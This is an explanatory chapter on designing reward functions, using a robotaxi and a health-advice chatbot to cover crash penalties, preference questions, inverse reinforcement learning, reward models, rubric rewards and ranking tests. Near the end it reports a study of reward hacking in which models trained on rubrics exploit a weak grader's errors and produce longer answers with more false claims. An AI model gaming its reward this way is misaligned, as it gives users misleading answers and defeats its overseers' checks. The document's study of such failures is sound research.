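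Governments already weigh small risks of death against everyday benefits by putting a dollar value on reducing those risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. Together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $11.6 million was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not how much money anyone would accept to die.

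If a taxi ride is worth $20 more to everyone involved than leaving the car parked, and a death is the only harm, then pricing a death at about $11.6 million makes the ride break even at about one death in 580,000 rides. A company might find that rate far too high, so the price it puts on a death needs the same check as any other weight.

Putting a price on harm makes the judgement public and lets the designer use a figure that officials have already had to defend. But willingness to pay depends on wealth. If the designer used each person's own figure, the car would drive more carefully in rich streets than in poor ones, which is a good reason to use a single official value. Adding up everyone's gains and losses also ignores who gets which. A saving for 580,000 passengers can cancel out the death of a pedestrian who never took a taxi. Some harms are also hard to convert into money at all.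 Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law, which can lead to a fine, days in court or time in prison, and also harms other people.

### Limits in place of penalties

The designer can also limit the chance of a crash and optimize the car's other objectives within that limit. Training then looks for the policy with the highest *J*(π) among those whose chance of a crash on any trip is at most, say, 1 in 100,000. Suppose the taxi can drive in four ways, and the designer wants the lowest total of minutes and crash penalties.

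| Driving style | Minutes per ride | Crashes per million rides | Total if a crash costs 1 million points | Total if a crash costs 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 | 20 | 38 | 20 |
| Normal | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20.5 |
| Careful | 20.5 | 2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Very careful | 25 | 1 | 26 | 25.1 |

A limit of 1 crash in 100,000 rides, or 10 per million, rules out the fast style. The car then picks the normal style because it is the quickest one left, and the limit gives no credit for being any safer. The million-point penalty leads to the careful style, which prevents three more crashes per million rides but adds half a minute to each ride. If the designer sets the penalty too low, at 100,000 points, the fast style wins. Using both avoids these problems, because the limit rules out the fast style even when the penalty is too low, and the penalty rewards safety beyond the limit.

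A limit also has to specify a unit, because a low crash rate per trip can still mean frequent crashes across a fleet. At one crash per 100,000 trips, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day would average one every two days. If no policy can meet the limit in heavy snow, the designer has to decide beforehand whether the car stays parked.

Some penalties look like limits. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the return for the whole stretch is −5, whatever the car earned before that. Otherwise, the reward for progress is multiplied by factors for speed, comfort and other qualities, so bad driving reduces the reward. This prevents the fault in the roundabout reward, where points for speed outweighed the penalty for a crash. But −5 is finite and the algorithm averages it with other returns,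 so a large enough gain can still justify a small chance of a crash.

### Asking people to choose between rides

People who can't put a number on a weight can often say which of two rides they would prefer. In the third step of their method, Shi and Knox use such choices to narrow down the weights. Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes saved and hard stops avoided, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ between 0 and 1. Each pair of weights is a point in a square. The ranking of rides depends only on the ratio of the weights, so all the points on a straight line from the corner (0, 0) give the same ranking.

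The designer first asks a passenger whether she would rather have a ride that is 5 minutes shorter or one with 5 fewer hard stops. If she chooses the smoother ride, *w*₂ is larger than *w*₁, and the designer discards the half of the square where *w*₂ is smaller. The designer then asks whether she would rather save 10 minutes or avoid 5 hard stops. If she takes the 10 minutes, avoiding a hard stop is worth between 1 and 2 minutes to her. Asking her to choose between saving 4 minutes and avoiding 3 hard stops cuts the remaining area in half again.

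With more outcomes, each answer rules out part of the region of possible weights, and an algorithm chooses questions that cut close to the region's centre. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows in proportion to *n* log κ, where *n* is the number of outcomes and κ rises with the precision that the designer wants. Making the weights ten times as precise therefore takes more questions, but not ten times as many. Because the designer invents the rides, they can always create a pair that makes a useful cut, and they can round the numbers to make them easier to read.

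Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers never conflict, but this also means that the method can't detect a mistake. Suppose avoiding a hard stop is really worth 0.2 minutes to the passenger, but she misreads the first question and chooses the smoother ride. The designer then discards every ratio below 1. Her later answers, however careful, can only bring the estimate down towards 1, which is five times too high. Repeating a few early questions would catch this.

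The method is even harder to use for rare harms. If avoiding a crash is worth a million minutes, the passenger has to choose the crash-free option about 20 times in a row before the halving reaches that value. By then she is choosing between saving a minute on each of a million rides and preventing one crash, and nobody has any experience of that choice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that detailed measurements of people's attitudes to risk are inconsistent across individuals, methods and contexts. It is probably safer to set a limit or a penalty for crashes first and use the questions for comfort, time and cost. Shi and Knox report no experiment showing how well people handle either kind of question.

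### Whose attitude to risk

All these calculations use the average return. In a report on AI systems that act with little supervision, Clatterbuck and colleagues use two bets to show what an average leaves out. In one, a coin toss wins you 10 or loses you 1. In the other, it wins you 1,000,010 or loses you 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost everyone would see them as very different. Most people are risk-averse, meaning that they will accept a lower average to reduce the chance of a bad result. The report describes experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions, and 13% to 29% chose by the average.

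A bigger crash penalty doesn't make a reward risk-averse in this sense. Suppose one version of the taxi's software causes exactly one crash a year. Another has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes 100 cars crash on the same day, and otherwise causes no crashes. Both average one crash a year, so their average scores are the same whatever the penalty. If the designer squares the year's number of crashes before multiplying by a million, the steady version loses 1 million points a year and the other loses 100 million on average. Squaring the total requires a score for the whole fleet's year, because a reward that scores each ride separately can't distinguish the two versions.

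In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) converts all outcomes to one unit, such as dollars, and describes a person's preferences by a function *U* of the total. She measures risk aversion as −*U″*/*U′*, which is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the total rises. She argues that no risk attitude is the "right" one and that a system should follow the attitude of whoever is making the decision. In one example, an AI system advised a patient to have a surgical test after an almost clear mammogram. The patient, who was less risk-averse than the system, got a second opinion and declined the test. She was free of cancer 25 years later, although a good result doesn't prove the choice was wise.

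The case for risk aversion is weaker when a gamble is repeated many times. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse one coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750 but would accept 100 of them, since the average gain tends toward $125 a toss (their report misprints this as $250). A taxi company can treat the risk of scratched bumpers the same way. The argument doesn't apply to a death, because the person who dies gets no share of the gains from other rides.

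The report mainly distinguishes between a system that represents its user and one that is simply a tool. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name should take the risks that person would take. For a tool, experts can offer a few sensible choices, as a pension provider does. The report reproduces a broker's three model portfolios, with 30%, 60% and 80% in shares and worst losses of 14%, 32% and 44%. The broker doesn't offer an all-share portfolio.

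A car shouldn't simply copy its passenger's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger so averse to the risk of being late that the car drives 30 mph over the speed limit. Paté-Cornell imagines a dashboard knob for setting the level of risk aversion, and expects liability problems if the car crashes with the knob set to a high risk tolerance. A passenger who turned that knob would also be choosing the level of risk for pedestrians, whereas the patient in Paté-Cornell's example was mainly risking her own health. The passenger-directed system mentioned earlier offers a more suitable choice between fast driving, comfortable driving and an emergency stop, and even its fast setting has a large collision penalty.

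When the developer doesn't know a person's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule is to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a car pool driver who finds the back seat belts broken may fix them without asking, even if that makes everyone late, but would need everyone's permission to drive without them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can be as bad as suffering a loss, and that treating losses as worse than missed gains is already a form of risk aversion. Their objection is persuasive for savings, where the gain and the loss are both money and go to the same person, but much less so for a taxi, where the gain is a few minutes and the loss may be a stranger's life.

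Developers have their own reasons for caution, including lawsuits and their reputation, and may make a system more cautious than its users want. Their choices also affect people who never use the system. According to the report, a few companies' choices may replace decisions that millions of people now make separately. Large numbers of risk-taking systems could also push cautious people into taking risks, just as driving slowly in Chicago becomes dangerous when traffic moves at 20 mph over the limit.

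### When stakeholders disagree

Suppose a passenger thinks the penalty for a crash should be 100,000 points, the taxi company thinks 1 million, and a resident with small children thinks 100 million. Of the four driving styles above, the fast one scores best under the passenger's penalty, the careful one under the company's, and the very careful one under the resident's.

| Way of combining their views | Crash penalty | Resulting style | What it gives up |
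|---|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 33.7 million | Very careful | Protection against exaggeration, since the largest number almost decides the result |
| Take the middle value | 1 million | Careful | Any account of how strongly the others feel |
| Take the most cautious | 100 million | Very careful | Time for everyone else, at one person's request |
| Set a limit of 10 crashes per million rides and let passengers choose within it | None | Normal, careful or very careful | The resident's say over anything within the limit |

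As with the clinic's thresholds, the designer could average the crash rates that each person's penalty would tolerate, instead of the penalties themselves. If a safe trip is worth 10 points, this gives a penalty of about 272,000, less than a hundredth of the earlier 33.7 million, because the most lenient person now has the most influence. Using the middle value prevents one extreme view from dominating and discourages exaggeration. But if two more passengers join the discussion, they and the first passenger can outvote the resident, who bears the risk and gets none of the rides. Taking the most cautious view protects her, but someone must then decide which views are reasonable, or one person could stop the service by naming an enormous penalty.

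A sensitivity analysis like the clinic's narrows the dispute before anyone chooses a method. The careful style is best for any penalty between about 167,000 and 4.5 million points, so the company and the resident only have to settle whether preventing a crash is worth more than 4.5 million minutes of passengers' time. They can discuss that as a choice between two driving styles, one of which takes four and a half minutes longer per ride and prevents one crash in every million rides.

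The designer could also use different weights in different places. Knox and colleagues suggest that the ideal may be many reward functions, or a single one that takes local stakeholders into account. Sisask's experiment shows one way to do this. Sisask drew most of the weights at random during training and gave them to the model as inputs, so one model learned to drive under many weightings. The aim was to fill a simulation with varied drivers, but a city could in principle set the weights for its own streets. Pedestrians would then face a different level of risk when they crossed the city boundary, and people who live on one side and work on the other might reasonably ask for a say in the weights on both sides.

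Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a stricter standard from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under this standard, the company can't justify the resident's risk by the minutes its passengers save. It would have to show that she benefits too, for example because the taxis replace more dangerous drivers on her street.

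## Derive the reward from people's actions, choices and written criteria

A designer who can't get reliable numbers from people can use other evidence of what they want. The roads drivers take show something about how they weigh time against tolls. Readers can pick the better of two answers, and doctors can write down what a good answer contains. An algorithm then turns this evidence into a reward. The designer still decides whose evidence to use and what to assume about the people who supplied it.

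### Learning from what people do

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies recordings of people doing a task and a description of the environment (its situations, the available actions and where each action leads). The algorithm then looks for the reward function that those people were pursuing. Ng and Russell set out the problem in this form in 2000. The first algorithms looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017).

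Real people are inconsistent, and the same driver may take the motorway on Monday and the side streets on Tuesday. Most later work therefore uses the maximum-entropy form, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that a person follows trajectory τ with probability

*P*(τ) = *e*^*G*(τ) / Σ *e*^*G*(τ′),

where *G* is the return and the sum runs over every possible trajectory τ′. Trajectories with higher returns are more likely, but none is impossible. If the reward is a weighted sum of terms, the best-fitting weights are those at which the model's trips have the same average minutes, tolls and so on as the recorded trips.

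Suppose the reward has two terms, time saved and money spent. On one journey the motorway saves 6 minutes and costs $4, and 73% of drivers take it. On another it saves 10 minutes and costs $5, and 88% take it. With two routes, the formula makes the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in return, which is about 1 for the first journey and 2 for the second. If a minute is worth *a* points and a dollar *b*, then 6*a* − 4*b* = 1 and 10*a* − 5*b* = 2, so *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2. We can therefore infer from the drivers' choices alone that they value a minute at $1.50.

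The overall size of the weights reflects how reliably people choose the better route. Doubling both weights would leave the value of a minute at $1.50 but raise the predicted share on the first motorway to 88%.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a road network with about 200 million situations. The demonstrations were de-identified trips, collected over two weeks, by people using Google Maps for directions. About 110 million routes were used for training and 10 million for validation. The reward for each stretch of road depended on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. One version also had a separate adjustable number for every stretch.

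The baseline was a formula that engineers had tuned by hand, which added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in certain regions, the relative gain was 24.1%.

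Much of the improvement came from the separate numbers for each stretch of road. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7% of car trips and a learned reward with general road features matched 45.5%. Adjusting the reward for each stretch individually raised this to 49.3%, and the full model reached 50.3%. Some of these adjustments made up for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm learned a large bonus for that stretch. The bonus improves the routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers prefer roads with gates.

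The study measured whether the system predicts what drivers do, which isn't quite the same as whether it serves them. People following directions may take a road only because the app suggested it, so the data could partly reflect Google's earlier formula. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which excludes scenic drives as well as errors. The records contain only travellers' choices, so if drivers like a shortcut through a residential street, the learned reward will favour it even if the traffic keeps residents awake.

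### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Adding a constant to a reward or rescaling all its weights usually doesn't change which policy is best. Other ambiguities disappear with more data. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and seeing which route they choose when the motorway is slow will help to distinguish the two.

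People's mistakes make their preferences ambiguous in a way that more data can't resolve. Suppose the clinic's nurse misses urgent messages more often in the last hour of her shift. She may be tired, or she may care less about patients who write in the evening. Either would produce the same records. An algorithm designed to treat all mistakes as random will infer that she cares less about these patients, and a system trained on the resulting reward will neglect them whenever it handles their messages.

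Armstrong and Mindermann make the argument general. They split a person into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and all their biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them. Three absurd accounts of the nurse therefore fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing (*R* = 0), and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
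- She wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of that, and always picks the action she likes least.

Watching a person for longer won't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything they do. A system that doesn't know the reward also risks a large loss. Whatever policy it adopts, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer.

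When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The three absurd accounts need only a few more instructions than a program for the behaviour itself. A realistic account, which separates the nurse's values from her tiredness and habits, is longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones. It also can't rule out an account with every value reversed, because changing the sign of the reward and of the planner takes almost no extra code. Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds in any reasonable language, but they don't prove it for every case.

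People rarely have this trouble with one another. Anyone at the clinic would say the nurse is tired, because they share assumptions about what nurses want and how people fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and conclude that a designer has to build some in. At the clinic, the designer could leave out the last hour, or ask the nurse to review those messages the next morning and use her second judgment. Google could get further without such assumptions because predicting a driver's route doesn't require separating preferences from mistakes. A system meant to do better than people, or to act where nobody has acted before, does have to separate them.

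### A written reward as evidence

Designers make mistakes too, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what they want, like any other behaviour. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and avoiding grass where possible. She tests her reward function on ground that contains only grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and drives into it because the function has no penalty for lava.

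Their method asks which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this formula for the world she had in mind. If *w̃* stands for the weights Alice wrote and *w** for the weights she really wants, they assume

*P*(*w̃* | *w**) ∝ *e*^(β*V*),

where *V* is the average true return, judged by *w**, of the behaviour that her formula produces in the training world. The number β says how good a designer she is. The robot then works backwards to the probability of each *w**. There was no lava in the training world, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain her formula equally well. The robot concludes that it knows how she feels about grass and doesn't know how she feels about lava.

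The robot also needs a rule for acting on this doubt. Suppose that crossing the lava saves 2 points, and the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice would want to deduct 100 points for it. Crossing still gains 2 − 1 = 1 point on average, so a robot that maximizes its average score would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which makes the robot go round. In simulated grid worlds, this did substantially better than following the written formula literally.

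The designer still has to choose which true rewards are possible, how likely each one is to begin with, and how cautious to be. Too much caution can also be a problem, since a robot that avoids everything missing from its training world will walk around even a harmless doormat.

### Learning from choices between two outputs

Nobody has recordings of people writing the perfect answer to every question a chatbot might get, but people can compare two answers. The usual formula for these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the route formula with just two options:

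*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number, *r*. Training adjusts it until it gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. If answer A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. The developer then uses *r* as the reward for answers that no rater has seen. Google Clips learned its quality scores for video in a similar way.

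These comparisons need no list of terms, unlike Shi and Knox's questions about rides, which find weights for terms the designer has already named. This helps when people can't say what makes an answer good, but it also means there is no way to look up how many points a false statement loses.

The designer makes the main value judgement when writing the instructions to raters. Suppose a user asks about chest pain after exercise. One reply suggests seeing a doctor this week, and the other says to call an ambulance now. Raters may choose differently depending on whether they are told to pick the more reassuring reply, the safer one or the one they would like to receive, and the reward model learns from the choices made under that instruction. A rater who can't check the medical advice may go by tone or length, or choose the reply that agrees with them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write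 in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based reward models tend to overfit superficial features, such as answer length, formatting quirks and raters' biases, and need many comparisons.

Combining the raters' choices can hide strong disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The model scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer six times in ten. Training then pushes the chatbot towards short answers for everyone, including the 40% who always prefer long ones.

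With three answers, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts that raters are indifferent, even though each has a clear favourite. A designer who records each rater's choices could find such splits and train a separate model for each group, but would then have to decide which group's model each user gets.

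### Criteria with points

A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer questions about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and a typical one has about 11 criteria, covering matters such as accuracy, completeness and whether the model asked for missing context. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each criterion as a sentence with a number of points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

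The following rubric is invented. A user writes that they have taken two of their heart tablets by mistake and asks whether they need to do anything.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which medicine it was and what dose | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Says to ring a pharmacist, doctor or poison line now | 8 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need an ambulance | 6 | Met | Not met |
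| Uses plain language | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says that an extra heart tablet is always harmless | −10 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | out of 25 | 15 (60%) | 11 (44%) |

The long answer contains a dangerous falsehood and still scores higher. The doctor who wrote this rubric, perhaps unintentionally, made the penalty for the falsehood smaller than the combined points for asking about the dose and listing symptoms. The short answer wins only if the penalty is more than 14 points. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory because good points can make up for bad ones and there is no minimum standard. The ClinConsensus test gives each case 30 criteria and awards nothing to an answer that falls below a threshold of 10, which its developers set with physicians' help. That rules out thin answers, and to rule out dangerous ones, a designer could make certain criteria reduce the whole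 score to zero, like the limit on crashes for the taxi.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without making clear why one should count more than another, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines. This would help show where a medical claim comes from, but a guideline on heart medicines is unlikely to specify how many points an answer should get for plain language.

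### How far graders agree with doctors

Doctors are too expensive to grade the millions of answers that a model produces in training. HealthBench uses another language model, GPT-4.1, to grade answers against its rubrics. To check this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on whether particular answers met particular criteria. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44.

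*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agree with one another, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians on a sample of 52 English cases, slightly below the 0.728 that physicians scored against each other. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) warns that even strong models can be inconsistent with each other when they grade against a rubric.

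Most of the physicians' disagreement is hard to explain. At least two physicians judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases and chance. Doctors agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Designers can therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but probably not by much, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

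A grader that agrees with doctors as much as they agree with each other may be good enough to compare two finished models. Training requires more of the grader, because it also rewards answers that the grader accepts by mistake.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tried rubrics as the reward for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, a grader checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, so meeting three optional criteria made up for one pitfall. In the other version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but it left the weighting to the grader, where nobody can inspect it.

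The next table compares ways of training on HealthBench conversations by their scores on 1,000 held-out conversations. All three rubric rows use the single mark.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
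| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, and those written by a language model that had been given a good answer were about as useful as the doctors' own. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics can also supplement rewards for checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, by scoring the reasoning as well as the result. One weakness in the evidence from Gunjal and colleagues is that the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in training and graded their main HealthBench comparison. Any grading mistakes that the trained model had learned to exploit could therefore also have raised its test score.

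Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this danger in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

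With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share of new credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or was merely on the right topic. In the heart-tablet rubric, such a grader might give all 8 points to an answer that asks for the medicine but not the dose.

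The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how much more likely the trained model is to produce its rubric-guided answers when it can see the rubric than when it can't. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, even though the grader's own scores were still rising.

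Better grading did not fix the rubric itself. After medical training with the stronger grader, panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

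Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics have too many criteria requiring content and too few forbidding it. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. A model can earn more points for inclusion by writing more, and the trained models' answers did get longer and include more false claims. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, with about 76% of points for inclusion and 23% for correctness or omission. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews on health questions, and 12,218 of those criteria described content to avoid.

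The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody in the study retrained a model on a better-balanced rubric. The study also used language models as judges and ran training only once per setup, and doctors might have rated the long answers differently. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training. One broad criterion, such as a large penalty for any false medical claim, would cover errors that nobody thought to list. But the grader would have to determine whether each claim is true, which is much harder than checking whether an answer mentions an ambulance.

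## Test the reward against human judgement before training

A designer can use a reward function to score runs before any system has trained on it, and compare those scores with people's judgement while mistakes are still easy to fix. This works whether the designer wrote the function by hand or learned it from people's choices.

### A ranking test

The test has four steps.

1. Collect runs of the task, some good, some mediocre and some bad, including at least one by a person who does the job well.
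2. Ask stakeholders to rank the runs without seeing their scores.
3. Calculate each run's return and rank the runs by it.
4. Find every pair that the two rankings put in a different order, and work out why.

A designer can invent the bad runs, including crashes, because scoring a run requires only the quantities the formula counts, such as minutes and tolls.

Suppose the taxi's designer goes back to the simplest reward, which gives 50 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point for each minute and 1 for each dollar of tolls. The table shows five versions of the same trip.

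| Run | Minutes | Tolls | Return | Rank by return | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, braking hard throughout | 13 | $4 | 33 | 1 | 3 |
| Motorway, with a person driving | 15 | $4 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Side streets, past a school at closing time | 19.5 | $0 | 30.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Side streets, avoiding the school | 20 | $0 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Stays parked | 0 | $0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The rankings disagree on three of the ten pairs. The hard-braking ride is faster than the person's and costs the same, so it will score higher whatever the weights on minutes and tolls. The designer has to add a term for discomfort. The reward function also needs a new term for the ride past the school, which is faster than the detour and costs the same.

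The hard-braking ride also scores higher than the detour. Doubling the weight on tolls would reverse their order, but it would be the wrong fix because people objected to the braking. It would also push the person's drive below both side-street rides.

People's rankings are sometimes wrong. For example, a passenger watching a video clip may not know about the toll, and may change her ranking when she hears of it. If passengers and residents rank the runs differently, the designer should repeat the comparison for each group, since a single merged ranking would hide the disagreement.

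Knox and colleagues note that a disagreement shows that the reward is flawed but not how serious the flaw is, though a strong preference suggests that it matters. They needed only one pair of runs, a crash and a parked car, to find the faulty driving rewards described earlier. To make informative pairs, they suggest taking a run with a fault, editing out the fault while changing as little else as possible, and comparing the two returns. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault.

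All runs should start from the same situation, especially if the reward includes shaping. With the earlier bonus of one point for each kilometre closer to the station, a ride that starts 10 km away earns 10 extra points and one that starts 3 km away earns 3, so comparing their rewards would mix the quality of the driving with the length of the trip.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It applies a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b, to people's ranking and the reward's:

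σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)).

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and *Y*₀ counts pairs that tie only in people's judgement. The result runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so the taxi table scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The formula uses only the pairs people judged, so they don't have to judge every pair.

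The coefficient can also compare policies by their average returns. The paper's example has the same returns as the earlier taxi trip: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips and succeeds on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks success first, then this policy, then parking, then a certain crash. People would probably rather leave the car parked than use this policy. They agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

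If the designer changes the crash penalty to 200 points, the policy's average return falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, which is below parking. All six pairs now agree and the coefficient is 1. But the reward's indifference point is 200/210, so driving still scores at least as well as parking if it crashes on no more than one trip in 21. The coefficient doesn't reflect this because none of the six pairs tests it.

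In this example, the reward ranks parking above a policy that crashes on a fraction *q* of trips only if the crash penalty is more than 10(1 − *q*)/*q* points. Any penalty above 90 passes the test if the policy crashes on one trip in ten, but the penalty has to be above 9,990 if it crashes on one in 1,000. A company that will accept one crash in 100,000 trips should therefore include a policy that crashes slightly more often than that. It will have to tell people the crash rate, since a few video clips won't show it.

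Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks that run indefinitely, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based reward shaping also leaves it unchanged if the runs in each pair share the same distribution of starting situations. The result for constants does not hold for taxi rides of different lengths, because an extra point per minute would favour the slower rides.

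### How many runs are enough

People can't rank thousands of runs. To check how closely results from a small set match those from a large one, Muslimani and colleagues calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions in a simple grid world, using the task's own score in place of a person's preferences. Coefficients from 12 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 runs, and using 25 runs raised this to 0.93. The runs also need to vary, because a fault in one part of the task won't show up in runs from another. They therefore took runs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores, and suggest human demonstrations would also work.

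More complicated tasks probably need more comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient in a racing game, using a set of 400 preferences. The coefficient reliably predicted preferences between trained agents only when the set was above a certain size. The paper's design experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

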